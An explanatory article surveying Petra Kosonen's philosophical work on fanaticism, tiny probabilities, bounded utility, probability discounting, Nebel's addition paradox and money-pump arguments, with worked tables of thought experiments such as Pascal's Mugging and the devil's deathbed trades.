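# Petra Kosonen on fanaticism, tiny probabilities and the value of the far future

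## The problem of tiny probabilities, and two responses: accept fanaticism or cap value

Petra Kosonen is a philosopher of decision theory and ethics who studies how much a very small chance of an enormously good or bad outcome should count when someone decides what to do. The question comes up whenever a modest, reliable benefit competes with a long shot at something vastly larger, as when a donor can either save a few lives for certain or pay for a slight reduction in the risk of human extinction. The standard theory of rational choice can give the long shot nearly all the weight. The three main responses among philosophers are to accept that result, to put an upper limit on how much any outcome counts, or to ignore probabilities below some threshold.

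*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis made up of six papers, examines all three. Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas supervised it. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's working paper on tiny probabilities and the far future, the paper was issued by the Global Priorities Institute, a research group in Oxford's philosophy faculty. After Oxford, Kosonen joined the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin, and is now a postdoctoral fellow at Stockholm University, on a project about catastrophic risks.

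### Expected utility and Pascal's Mugging

In decision theory, a prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the prospect with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kosonen illustrates this rule with charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so it saves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives in expectation and ranks above A. Many people would accept this ranking. But a charity with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves 10 in expectation, and so does every later charity in the series, up to Charity Z, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. A donor who picks Z over A lets someone die for a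 chance of success smaller than the chance of a fair coin landing heads 86 times in a row.

One argument for maximizing expected utility is that it pays off in the long run, because average gains tend towards the expected figure as the number of gambles grows. Kosonen answers with a story in which Satan offers humanity a coin flip every fifty years. Heads would create a stupendous number of happy planets, while tails would bring everyone on Earth fifty years of torment. The chance that the coin ever lands heads in a billion years is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros), yet the prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected utility. If humanity keeps accepting, it will almost certainly get only torment in the long run. A stronger argument relies on a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. One of those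 axioms, continuity, matters for the idea of an upper limit on value.

Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging grew out of informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In it, a stranger on the street asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give the victim a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that this is true, the expected gain is still 1,000 happy days. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can promise more days.

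Perhaps the victim's confidence should fall faster than the promises grow. Robin Hanson suggested that it should because, in a world with many people, very few can control the fate of all the others, so a claim to offer such power deserves less belief the more people it covers. Kosonen points out that this reason is weaker when the stranger promises the victim a longer life, since it is not so surprising for a person to control their own future.

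Paying the mugger is an example of fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, a large enough payoff at that probability is better. A parallel version covers losses. Expected utility theory implies fanaticism only if utility has no upper limit. In that case, there is always some payoff worth more than *u*/*p*, and a probability *p* of getting it has higher expected utility than a sure good worth *u*. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more than a trillion lives would be better than saving one life for certain, if each life counts equally.

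### The devil at the deathbed

Dropping expected utility is not enough to avoid this conclusion, because Beckstead and Thomas (2023) reach much the same one without it in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on.

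| Trades made | Years of happy life on the ticket | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.99 |
| 700 | 1 followed by 700 zeros | about 0.5 |
| 6,900 | 1 followed by 6,900 zeros | about 0.001 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | about 2 in 10²² |

Each swap looks worth taking, but a person who accepts all 50,000 dies that night, having passed up ten billion years of life at odds of 99 to 1.

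Each trade relies on what Kosonen calls anti-timidity, the principle that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. This principle only compares neighbouring tickets in the table, but transitivity connects the first ticket to the last: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Applied 50,000 times, transitivity puts the nearly worthless ticket above the sure year. The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers, since the devil can begin with any sure good and aim for any probability above zero. The slight drops also can't approach some floor without ever passing it, because Beckstead and Thomas define "slight" so that, once the probability is close to the supposed floor, one more slight drop reaches it and another goes below.

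That leaves three options. A theory can be "reckless", which is Beckstead and Thomas's term for nearly the same thing as fanaticism. It can be "timid", meaning that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability. Or it can violate transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe, and they largely leave the debate over transitivity to others.

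*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) offers a defence of sorts for timidity, arguing for "moderate" theories, meaning any that reject fanaticism. Barrett compares the devil's offers to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, if the line between negligible and serious probabilities is vague, no single trade will look like the one that crosses it. This explains well why each trade is tempting even though the result of taking them all is not. It also means accepting anti-timidity only for probabilities on the serious side of the line.

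Beckstead and Thomas have a further case that makes the restriction look costly. Suppose a distant galaxy, beyond anyone's influence, contains *n* happy lives with probability *p*. People here can do one of two things:

- add *n* lives with a minute probability *q*, in circumstances where the distant galaxy is empty;
- add a trillion times as many lives with probability *p*, a trillion times as large as *q*, in exactly the circumstances where the distant lives exist.

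The bigger, likelier gain seems obviously better. But when both galaxies are counted together, adding the few lives yields *n* lives with probability *p* + *q*, while adding the many yields vastly more than *n* with the slightly lower probability *p*. For some values of these numbers, a timid theory implies that this trade is not worth making.

### From a distant planet to fanaticism

The galaxy case relies on separability, the principle that what happens in distant places people cannot affect is irrelevant to which of their options is better. Separability and stochastic dominance together yield a direct proof of fanaticism. Ordinary dominance is the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some possible state. Stochastic dominance depends only on probabilities, so one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely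 to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, an even chance of saving one life or three stochastically dominates an even chance of saving one or two, even if different coins settle the two gambles.

Kosonen's thesis uses a planet named Twin Earth to set out the proof, which builds on work by Hayden Wilkinson and Jeffrey Russell. The table uses Kosonen's labels and Barrett's simpler numbers. It covers five equally likely states, and each entry is a number of happy lives. "Safe" gives one life for certain, and "Risky" gives a 0.2 chance of 1,000.

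| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twin Earth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky with Twin Earth | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe with Twin Earth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The proof takes three steps.

1. Sort the bottom two rows from worst to best. Risky with Twin Earth gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, and Safe with Twin Earth gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each figure with probability 0.2.
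2. The sorted lists differ only in the last place, where Risky has 1,000 against 5. By stochastic dominance, Risky with Twin Earth is better.
3. Nobody making the choice can affect Twin Earth. By separability, Risky must be better than Safe without it.

The same method works for any probability, including those much smaller than 0.2. For a chance of one in a million, suppose Twin Earth has a million equally likely states, with populations from 0 to 999,999, and is empty in the one state where Risky yields any lives. Risky is then better than one sure life if it yields more than a million. The proof assumes that a life counts the same wherever it is lived. It does not assume expected utility, and it needs separability only for "simple" prospects, those with a finite number of possible outcomes.

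But Russell found that separability contradicts stochastic dominance if it holds for all prospects, including those with infinitely many possible outcomes. Kosonen presents the contradiction using the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and, if that takes *n* flips, creates 2ⁿ happy lives. A slightly worse game creates 2ⁿ − 1. Stochastic dominance ranks the original game above the worse one. Separability then implies that a pair of original games, one on Earth and one on a distant planet, is better than a pair of worse games.

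The games can be correlated by having them share coins. Both better games use the same dime, so together they create 2 × 2ⁿ lives. The worse games use that dime and one flip of a penny. If the penny lands heads, the worse game on Earth creates one life and the distant one creates 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. If it lands tails, these numbers are swapped. On its own, each worse game still has the required odds: one life with probability 1/2, three with 1/4, seven with 1/8, and so on. But together they create 1 + (2 × 2ⁿ − 1) = 2 × 2ⁿ lives in every state, the same as the better pair. The better pair is therefore both better than the worse pair and equally good.

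A defender of fanaticism could keep separability only for simple prospects, which is all the Twin Earth proof needs. Russell objects that there is no reason to restrict it this way. If a distant planet is irrelevant because we can't affect it, it should still be irrelevant when its future has infinitely many possibilities.

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, agrees that the finite version is inadequate, and adds that real uncertainty about remote events, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt, plausibly ranges over infinitely many values. Wilkinson instead proposes restricting separability to cases where the remote events are probabilistically independent of the options at hand, so that learning how one turned out would give no clue about the other. Russell's games depend on the same dime, so the restricted principle does not apply to them and the contradiction disappears.

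The Twin Earth proof is no longer available either, because Twin Earth is empty exactly when Risky succeeds. Wilkinson replaces it with an independent background whose value is extremely uncertain, with probabilities that fall slowly as the values become more extreme in either direction. A sure gain of one life lifts the total over a given level only if the background falls short of that level by less than one life. A one-in-a-million chance of a vast gain, when it succeeds, also makes up for a huge range of larger shortfalls. If the background is spread widely enough, shortfalls of less than one life are so rare compared with larger ones that the gamble is at least as likely as the sure gain to reach any given level. The gamble then stochastically dominates the sure gain, and by restricted separability the same ranking holds in the original choice.

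This restriction needs a justification, since Russell's question defeated the other one. Wilkinson's best answer is that stochastic dominance and transitivity are more certain than separability, so a reasonable person keeps as much separability as those two principles allow. Another answer appeals to risk. Adding a second bet on the same side of a coin doubles a gamble, while adding a bet on the opposite side hedges it, so perhaps correlated prospects deserve special treatment. Wilkinson rejects this defence because the restricted principle, combined with stochastic dominance, implies not just fanaticism but almost every ranking of expected value theory, which leaves hardly any room for caution about risk. So the argument survives Russell's attack, but in a less intuitive form, because the thought that ancient Egypt is irrelevant to present choices never seemed to depend on whether anything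 was correlated with what happened there.

Fanatics also face a problem with the St. Petersburg game, because they must rank it above every finite prize even though it only pays finite prizes. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for a game that always pays one life more than the standard game. This ticket is better than a standard one by stochastic dominance. Yet whatever the ticket turns out to pay, the fanatic would then prefer a new standard ticket. Kosonen notes that this pattern also exposes fanatics to exploitation.

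Barrett also raises the practical worry that, on modest further assumptions, fanatics should prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome to every finite good, and so should spend their lives pursuing such chances. Barrett concludes that separability makes trouble for everyone, and that fanatics who retreat to a weaker version have little reason left to prefer their view to a moderate one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, had judged moderation to be worse, counting the refusal of attractive trades and the dependence on ancient Egypt among its severe problems. Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive and does not endorse fanaticism.

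### An upper limit on utility

Orthodox decision theory already offers a way to avoid fanaticism through its continuity axiom. The axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is worse than B. Let A be a St. Petersburg game with infinite expected utility, B one happy life and C nothing. Any gamble with a chance of A, however small, has infinite expected utility and is therefore better than B, which violates continuity. Keeping the axiom therefore requires an upper bound on utility and, by a parallel argument, a lower bound.

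Beckstead and Thomas explain that defenders of a ceiling can still value the billionth happy life as much as the first if they separate value from utility. Each life adds the same value, while utility, which guides choices under risk, rises more and more slowly. The ceiling then expresses extreme caution about risk. Suppose a total welfare of *W* has utility 100 × *W*/(*W* + 10), which climbs towards 100 without reaching it. A one-in-a-million chance of any prize then adds less than 0.0001 to expected utility. Starting from zero, nobody should give up more than about a hundred-thousandth of a unit of welfare for it, whatever the mugger promises. The devil's customer also has a reason to stop trading, because a long enough life is already close to the ceiling. Kosonen warns that the ceiling has to be fairly low, or choices that look fanatical come back.

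A low ceiling on value causes problems even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Barrett imagines a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ lives. If the world's value is already near the ceiling, saving the thousand can rank higher. A ceiling can even favour a tiny chance of a very small benefit. Suppose someone is almost certain that the world holds ten billion people, but gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to being alone in it. They can choose an action that adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world holds ten billion people, or one that adds a single life if they are alone. If the value of ten billion lives is close enough to the ceiling, the second action ranks higher.

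Kosonen's own objection is to combining a ceiling with total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The combination conflicts with what economists call ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Kosonen's example involves Alice and a large number of other people whom her choice cannot affect. We can put numbers on this using the utility formula above and a fair coin flip. Safe gives Alice a welfare of 10 either way, while Risky gives her 30 on heads and 5 on tails. The others have a combined welfare of 990 on heads and 0 on tails, whichever option Alice gets.

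| | Heads: total welfare (utility) | Tails: total welfare (utility) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, Safe | 10 (50) | 10 (50) | 50 |
| Alice alone, Risky | 30 (75) | 5 (33.3) | 54.2 |
| Alice and others, Safe | 1,000 (99.01) | 10 (50) | 74.5 |
| Alice and others, Risky | 1,020 (99.03) | 5 (33.3) | 66.2 |

Risky is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else. It gives her more welfare on average, and it is still better for her if the formula's risk aversion about total welfare is applied to her own welfare. Yet when everyone's welfare is included, the theory ranks Safe higher by a wide margin. On heads, the world's value is already so near the ceiling that Alice's extra 20 units add almost nothing, while on tails her loss of 5 counts in full.

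The combination fails whatever Alice's attitude to risk. Kosonen considers a gamble with even odds of raising or lowering Alice's welfare by a fixed amount. Suppose the gamble were at least as good overall as no change, however much welfare the rest of the world contained. Then each further increase of that amount would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would have no upper bound. So if utility has an upper bound, no change is better overall at some level of background welfare. By the same reasoning, if utility has a lower bound, the gamble is better overall at some level. Whichever option is better for Alice, the theory therefore ranks the other one higher at some level of background welfare.

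The result fits a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If individual good and overall good both follow expected utility, and ex ante Pareto holds, then overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With no limit on how many people might exist, such a sum has no cap. A defender of the cap could rank populations by average welfare instead, which is bounded if each person's welfare is, but then adding people with miserable lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Someone who cares about total welfare and wants a cap has to reject ex ante Pareto, and with it one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism. Kosonen takes this to undermine capping value as an alternative to fanaticism, but concedes that the remaining response, ignoring tiny probabilities, also violates ex ante Pareto, so the principle gives no reason to prefer ignoring tiny probabilities to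 capping value, or the reverse.

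## Ignoring tiny probabilities: the versions of the rule and a paradox it may solve

Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who proposed an early version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713, also suggested a way to deal with its infinite value. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". Under this rule, which Kosonen calls probability discounting, a decision-maker treats anything less likely than some threshold as having no chance at all. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel instead proposed that each extra coin is worth less to a person the more coins they already have. This makes the game's value finite when it pays money, but perhaps not when it pays in days of life.

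Bradley Monton defended probability discounting in 2019, arguing for it partly by elimination. To avoid giving up everything for a long shot, a person has to limit either the huge values or the tiny probabilities. Monton thinks limiting the values is wrong in ethics, because one can always add more people to the calculation, and their welfare matters however many others there already are. Shrinking the probabilities without taking them to zero doesn't work either, since Pascal's mugger can always promise more to make up for it. Monton's more basic reason is that people live only once, and maximizing expected utility gives too little weight to how that one life actually goes. Nicholas Smith makes a weaker claim, that ignoring tiny probabilities is permissible but not required. Smith argues that people should already ignore outcomes with probability zero under decision theory, and that they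 can't be required to be infinitely precise in a practical activity like deciding.

### Where to put the threshold

The 18th-century French thinkers Buffon and Condorcet based their thresholds on the risk of dying on a given day. Monton's threshold is far lower.

| | Threshold | Reason | Value of the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore | About 13 coins |
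| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which keeps nobody awake | About 17 coins |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of some 50 tails in a row | About 50 coins |

The last column assumes that the game pays in coins instead of happy lives. Each possible number of flips *n* then adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 coin to the expected value, and the threshold determines how many of these coins count. Under Buffon's threshold, 13 coins count, since the chance that the game takes exactly 14 flips is 1 in 16,384. Bernoulli remarked that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play, which fits the two older thresholds better than Monton's.

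Monton's threshold is also too low to deal with the mugging as described earlier. The victim thinks the mugger has a one in a quadrillion chance of keeping the promise, which is about twice the threshold, so the promised days would still count in full.

Monton regards the threshold as subjective within reason. A threshold of 1/2 would be irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable, but people may choose different thresholds between these. Kosonen accepts that a subjective threshold may suit choices about one's own life, but finds it less suitable in ethics, where the question is which prospect is really better. *Expected Value Fanaticism* also describes a version of the rule that needs no numerical threshold. People set aside whatever they know will not happen, then maximize expected utility over the rest. This avoids fanaticism only if people can know that the very unlikely outcomes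 won't occur.

### What to ignore

Naive discounting drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then ranks prospects by expected utility. But an outcome's probability depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose a drug is certain to cure a patient at some moment in the next 24 hours, and every second is equally likely. A day has 86,400 seconds, so recovery at any particular second has a probability of 1 in 86,400. Someone with Buffon's threshold who describes the outcomes this way would ignore every possible recovery.

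Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as different only if one is better than the other. This merges all the recoveries into one outcome if their timing doesn't matter. But if an earlier recovery is even slightly better, they become distinct and each falls below the threshold. People could lower the threshold in such cases until some outcome is no longer ignored. Even that fails when an ideally sharp dart lands at random on a board where every point has a different payoff, since the chance of hitting any particular point is zero.

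Naive discounting also violates dominance. If one ticket's chance of paying a million dollars is below the threshold and another ticket pays nothing, the first can't turn out worse and might turn out much better, yet naive discounting ranks them equally. A lexical version uses the neglected outcomes to break ties, so it correctly ranks the first ticket higher, but it still violates dominance in more complicated cases.

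State discounting instead ignores improbable states of the world, such as the state in which one's act makes a difference. One version compares each option with doing nothing. It treats all the circumstances in which this comparison has the same result as one state, and ignores any state whose probability is below the threshold. Kosonen tests this version with two space programmes that might extend humanity's lifespan beyond the billion years for which Earth stays habitable. Utility equals the lifespan in billions of years. The table leaves out a small cost that both programmes share.

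| | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Event 3 (1%) | Event 4 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Doing nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is better in event 2 and equally good otherwise, so it dominates Programme 2. Now suppose the threshold is just above 2%, which is implausibly high but makes the arithmetic easy. Under Programme 1, events 2 and 3 both lead to five billion years, so they form a single state with a probability of 2%, which drops out. That leaves (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1)/0.98 ≈ 1.03. Under Programme 2, event 2 joins event 1 in a 4% state, so only event 3 drops out, leaving (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1)/0.99 ≈ 1.04. State discounting ranks the dominated programme higher because event 2, the only event in which the programmes differ, counts only for Programme 2.

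Comparing the options directly with each other can lead to a cycle. Kosonen's example uses a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2%. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing. B always pays $10. C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1.

- A is better than B, because the 2% chance just reaches the threshold and makes A worth $20.
- B is better than C, because the 1% chance of $1,000 drops out and leaves $10 against $1.
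- C is better than A, because the numbers 1 and 2 now form separate states of 1% each. Both drop out, leaving $1 against nothing.

If we divide up the states by looking at all three options together, B is the best of the three. But A is better than B when they are the only options, so adding C changes which of them to choose.

Tail discounting avoids these faults. It orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and takes the expected utility. If two prospects tie, the one with the higher full expected utility ranks higher. With a threshold of 2%, tail discounting gives the following results for the space programmes.

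| | 1 billion years | 2 billion years | 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1, in full | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Programme 1, without its tails | 93% | 3% | 0% |
| Programme 2, in full | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Programme 2, without its tails | 93% | 3% | 0% |

The programmes tie at (0.93 × 1 + 0.03 × 2)/0.96 ≈ 1.03, so their full expected utilities, 1.11 and 1.08, break the tie in favour of Programme 1. The method respects dominance in general because every prospect loses the same amount of probability at each end. Describing outcomes in finer detail does no harm either, since splitting an outcome into many similar ones doesn't change the order. Stochastic discounting is similar, but it keeps the extreme outcomes and counts them as no better or worse than the most extreme level that is likely enough to matter. Kosonen finds these two versions the most plausible, though people who follow them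 can be exploited.

Still, tail discounting does not always protect the victim of the mugging. If someone thinks they have a serious chance of going to heaven, outcomes as good as the mugger's prize are already in the middle of their distribution, not in the tail, so they should pay.

### Small probabilities and small differences

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this weakness affects nearly every choice of practical interest. In the usual examples, the great outcome is almost impossible unless someone takes the gamble. But a voter's candidate may already have about a 50% chance of winning. Voting raises that chance very slightly, while staying at home gives the voter an hour of television whoever wins. Neither election result is improbable enough to be in the tails, so tail discounting gives the tiny change in probability the same weight as expected value theory does.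 If a win is worth a trillion hours of television, a one-in-a-billion increase in its probability is worth a thousand hours.

A ceiling on utility doesn't solve the problem either. When a superb outcome is already likely, a sure improvement will probably come on top of that outcome, where utility is already close to the ceiling and can barely increase. Even a tiny increase in the chance of the superb outcome can then be worth more than the sure improvement.

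Tarsney goes on to prove that no reasonable rule fully avoids such verdicts. To avoid them, a rule would need some sure improvement and some probability *p* such that the improvement is always better than shifting a probability of *p* or less from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the outcomes are and whatever the starting odds. This conflicts with three assumptions:

- Preferences never run in a circle.
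- Getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain.
- Every outcome could be better. (For losses, the assumption is that every outcome could be worse.)

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose someone always prefers one extra happy life in every state to a shift of one third in probability. The table gives the number of happy lives in each of three equally likely states.

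| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second prospect | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Third prospect | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth prospect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each row adds one life in every state to the row above and then takes four away in a single state. This person therefore prefers each row to the one above it. But the first row gives four lives for certain and the last gives three, so they must also prefer the first row to the last, and their preferences form a cycle. Someone who neglects only shifts of one in a quadrillion faces the same problem with a quadrillion states and a quadrillion trades.

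The proof does not assume expected utility or separability, or even that people have a preference between every two prospects. Tarsney thinks the easiest assumption to question is that preferences never run in circles, and he describes a rule, quantile discounting, that violates it. The rule compares two prospects rank by rank (for example, median outcome against median outcome) and favours the one that is better at nearly all ranks. It always prefers the sure improvement to a small enough shift, but its preferences run in very long circles. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) presents much the same choice between fanatical verdicts and cycles.

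None of this proves fanaticism. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike it should allow themselves to have no preference between a sure improvement and a small shift, at least until their earlier choices commit them to one. The argument also relies on the judgment that voting and the mugging are alike. A defender of tail discounting could say that pursuing a great outcome is less absurd when it is already a serious possibility than when it almost certainly won't happen. But the defender would then be conceding that discounting doesn't change how we evaluate most real long shots.

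### Nebel's paradox

Small probabilities also add up across people, and Kosonen uses this to answer a paradox in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. The paradox concerns what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion units, while two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have two trillion.

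Nebel, in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, argues for the Repugnant Conclusion by starting with a single person. A couple can conceive a child, Sally, in three ways. The numbers are levels of welfare, and state 1 has a tiny probability, such as one in a googolplex.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 100 | Sally never exists |
| Improved gamble | 101 | 1 |
| Mediocre life | 2 | 2 |

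The improved gamble is better for Sally than the original one, because she is better off in state 1 and has a life worth living in state 2. The mediocre life is better for her than the improved gamble, because the gamble would almost certainly leave her worse off. By transitivity, a sure mediocre life is better for Sally than a tiny chance of a wonderful one, which is not yet a repugnant conclusion.

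The second stage moves to populations. Suppose a one-in-ten-million chance of a wonderful life is worse for a person than a sure mediocre life, and compare three prospects:

1. Ann has a wonderful life.
2. One of ten million other possible people, chosen at random, has a wonderful life, and the rest never exist.
3. All ten million have mediocre lives.

The first two are equally good, since each guarantees one wonderful life and treats nobody unfairly. The third is better than the second for each of the ten million. If what is better for everyone is better overall, the third is also better than the first, which means that many mediocre lives are better than one wonderful life. The same method leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

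This last step uses a form of ex ante Pareto that covers only prospects with no risk of inequality. Nebel defends it by induction. If only one person might exist, what is better for that person is surely better overall. And if the principle holds for some number of people, adding one more person for whom the same prospect is also better should not reverse the ranking.

In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen (2021) accepts the conclusion about Sally but argues that one more person can reverse the ranking. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and many couples face the same choice as Sally's parents. Each gamble has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of producing a wonderful life.

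| Couples who gamble | Chance of a wonderful life for each child | Chance of at least one wonderful life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | Just under 1 in a million |
| 11 | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 99.995% |

Each child's chance of a wonderful life is always negligible, so the mediocre life is better for every child. But with the eleventh couple, the chance of at least one wonderful life rises above the threshold, and from then on it counts. In the second stage of Nebel's argument, the chances are not independent, and the contrast is even sharper because each of the ten million has a negligible chance of a wonderful life, yet it is certain that one of them will have one.

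The ranking reverses only if a non-negligible chance is also worth taking. For this, Kosonen relies on a principle called Risky Non-Repugnance, which says that any non-negligible chance of at least one wonderful life is better than any number of certain mediocre lives. The principle suits views like Parfit's perfectionism, which holds that losing one of the best things in life makes things worse even if it brings great benefits. Nebel had objected that perfectionism is absurdly reckless because it requires people to pursue the best things in life however small the chance of getting them. With discounting, perfectionists can ignore the smallest chances and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion.

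### The price of giving up ex ante Pareto

Kosonen argues that anyone who discounts has to reject ex ante Pareto anyway. If someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd of a million people, and the falling bullet has a 90% chance of hitting somebody, each person's risk is about 1 in 1.1 million, well below Condorcet's threshold. On that threshold, the shot is better for everyone, because it gives them a few seconds of excitement at a negligible risk. Anyone who accepted both discounting and ex ante Pareto would therefore have to approve of the shot, and of any other harm, however severe, that falls on one unlucky member of a large enough crowd. Kosonen concludes that a prospect can be worse overall even though it is better for everyone. Parents may still decide by what is good for their own child, so Sally's parents can choose the mediocre life even if many other couples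 face the same choice.

The gunfire example can also count against discounting. Without a threshold, a small risk of serious injury outweighs a moment's excitement, so the shot is worse for each person and ex ante Pareto gives the right answer. Parfit listed ignoring tiny chances among five mistakes in moral mathematics, and warned against it when an act may affect very many people.

How often the conflict matters depends on the threshold. With Monton's threshold, a crowd would need about two quadrillion people before a near-certain injury to one of them could be a negligible risk for each. No crowd on Earth is nearly that large, so giving up ex ante Pareto would rarely matter in practice. Kosonen's answer to the paradox would still work, since the Repugnant Conclusion is about imaginable populations of any size. But with a threshold that low, the rule also fails to block the mugger's argument.

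People who want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion may have few other options. The first stage of Nebel's argument assumes that an extra chance of a life worth living is good for a person who might otherwise never exist. One could question this assumption, but Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that a version of the conclusion follows without it, from Pareto principles and very minimal principles of prudence.

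In *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, Barrington (2022) objects to combining discounting with the view that wonderful lives are superior to any number of mediocre ones. Suppose the discounting threshold is one in a million and wonderful lives start at a welfare of 80. Heaven is a life with a welfare of about 100, and hell is a life with a welfare of about −100.

| | One state with a probability of 1 in a million | A million states, each just under 1 in a million | One state with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 |
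|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80 | Hell | Hell |
| Option Z | Just under 80 | Heaven | Just under 80 |

Someone who ignores improbable states one at a time ignores all million states in the middle column, although their combined probability is 99.9%. In the states that remain, only A offers a wonderful life, so A ranks above Z. Yet A leads to hell with a probability of 99.9999%, while Z leads to heaven with a probability of 99.9% and otherwise to a very good life.

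Tail discounting would not ignore the outcomes in the middle column, since they make up most of each prospect. But the other half of the problem comes from superiority. If the chance of a wonderful life is all that matters, a slightly higher chance of one can outweigh near-certain hell. Barrington considers giving the avoidance of horrible lives the same priority, but says the problem would come back with lives just above the horrible range.

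This objection affects many of the people who need Kosonen's solution. A total utilitarian who discounts can also reject Nebel's induction, provided that a wonderful life is worth more than ten million mediocre ones in the example with eleven couples. But total utilitarians accept the Repugnant Conclusion anyway, and many of those who reject it believe in superiority. Kosonen replies that the alternatives have ugly implications too. Total utilitarians who maximize expected value without discounting must sometimes prefer the certainty of many terrible lives, with a small chance of adding a vast number of barely good ones, to the certainty of any number of very good lives.

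## Whether people who ignore tiny probabilities can be exploited

A money pump is a series of choices that leads a person to pay for something they could have kept for free. In *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024), which began as a chapter of the Oxford thesis, Kosonen argues that probability discounting, or ignoring tiny probabilities, exposes people to money pumps because it violates two axioms of expected utility theory, Independence and Continuity. All the versions of probability discounting that Kosonen considers, including tail discounting, violate both axioms.

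### Independence and Continuity

According to the Independence axiom, if prospect X is better than prospect Y, then a chance *p* of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided the person gets the same third thing, Z, if the chance fails. Expected utility theory needs this axiom because the theory values a gamble by adding up what each possible outcome contributes, so one outcome's contribution can't depend on the others.

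Continuity, the axiom behind the upper limit on utility, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who violates it. This person prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for a chance at a second bar. Expected utility theory needs Continuity because it assigns every outcome a finite number as its utility, and no finite number is low enough to represent this person's attitude to death. The theory's other two axioms are transitivity and completeness (the ability to compare any two prospects).

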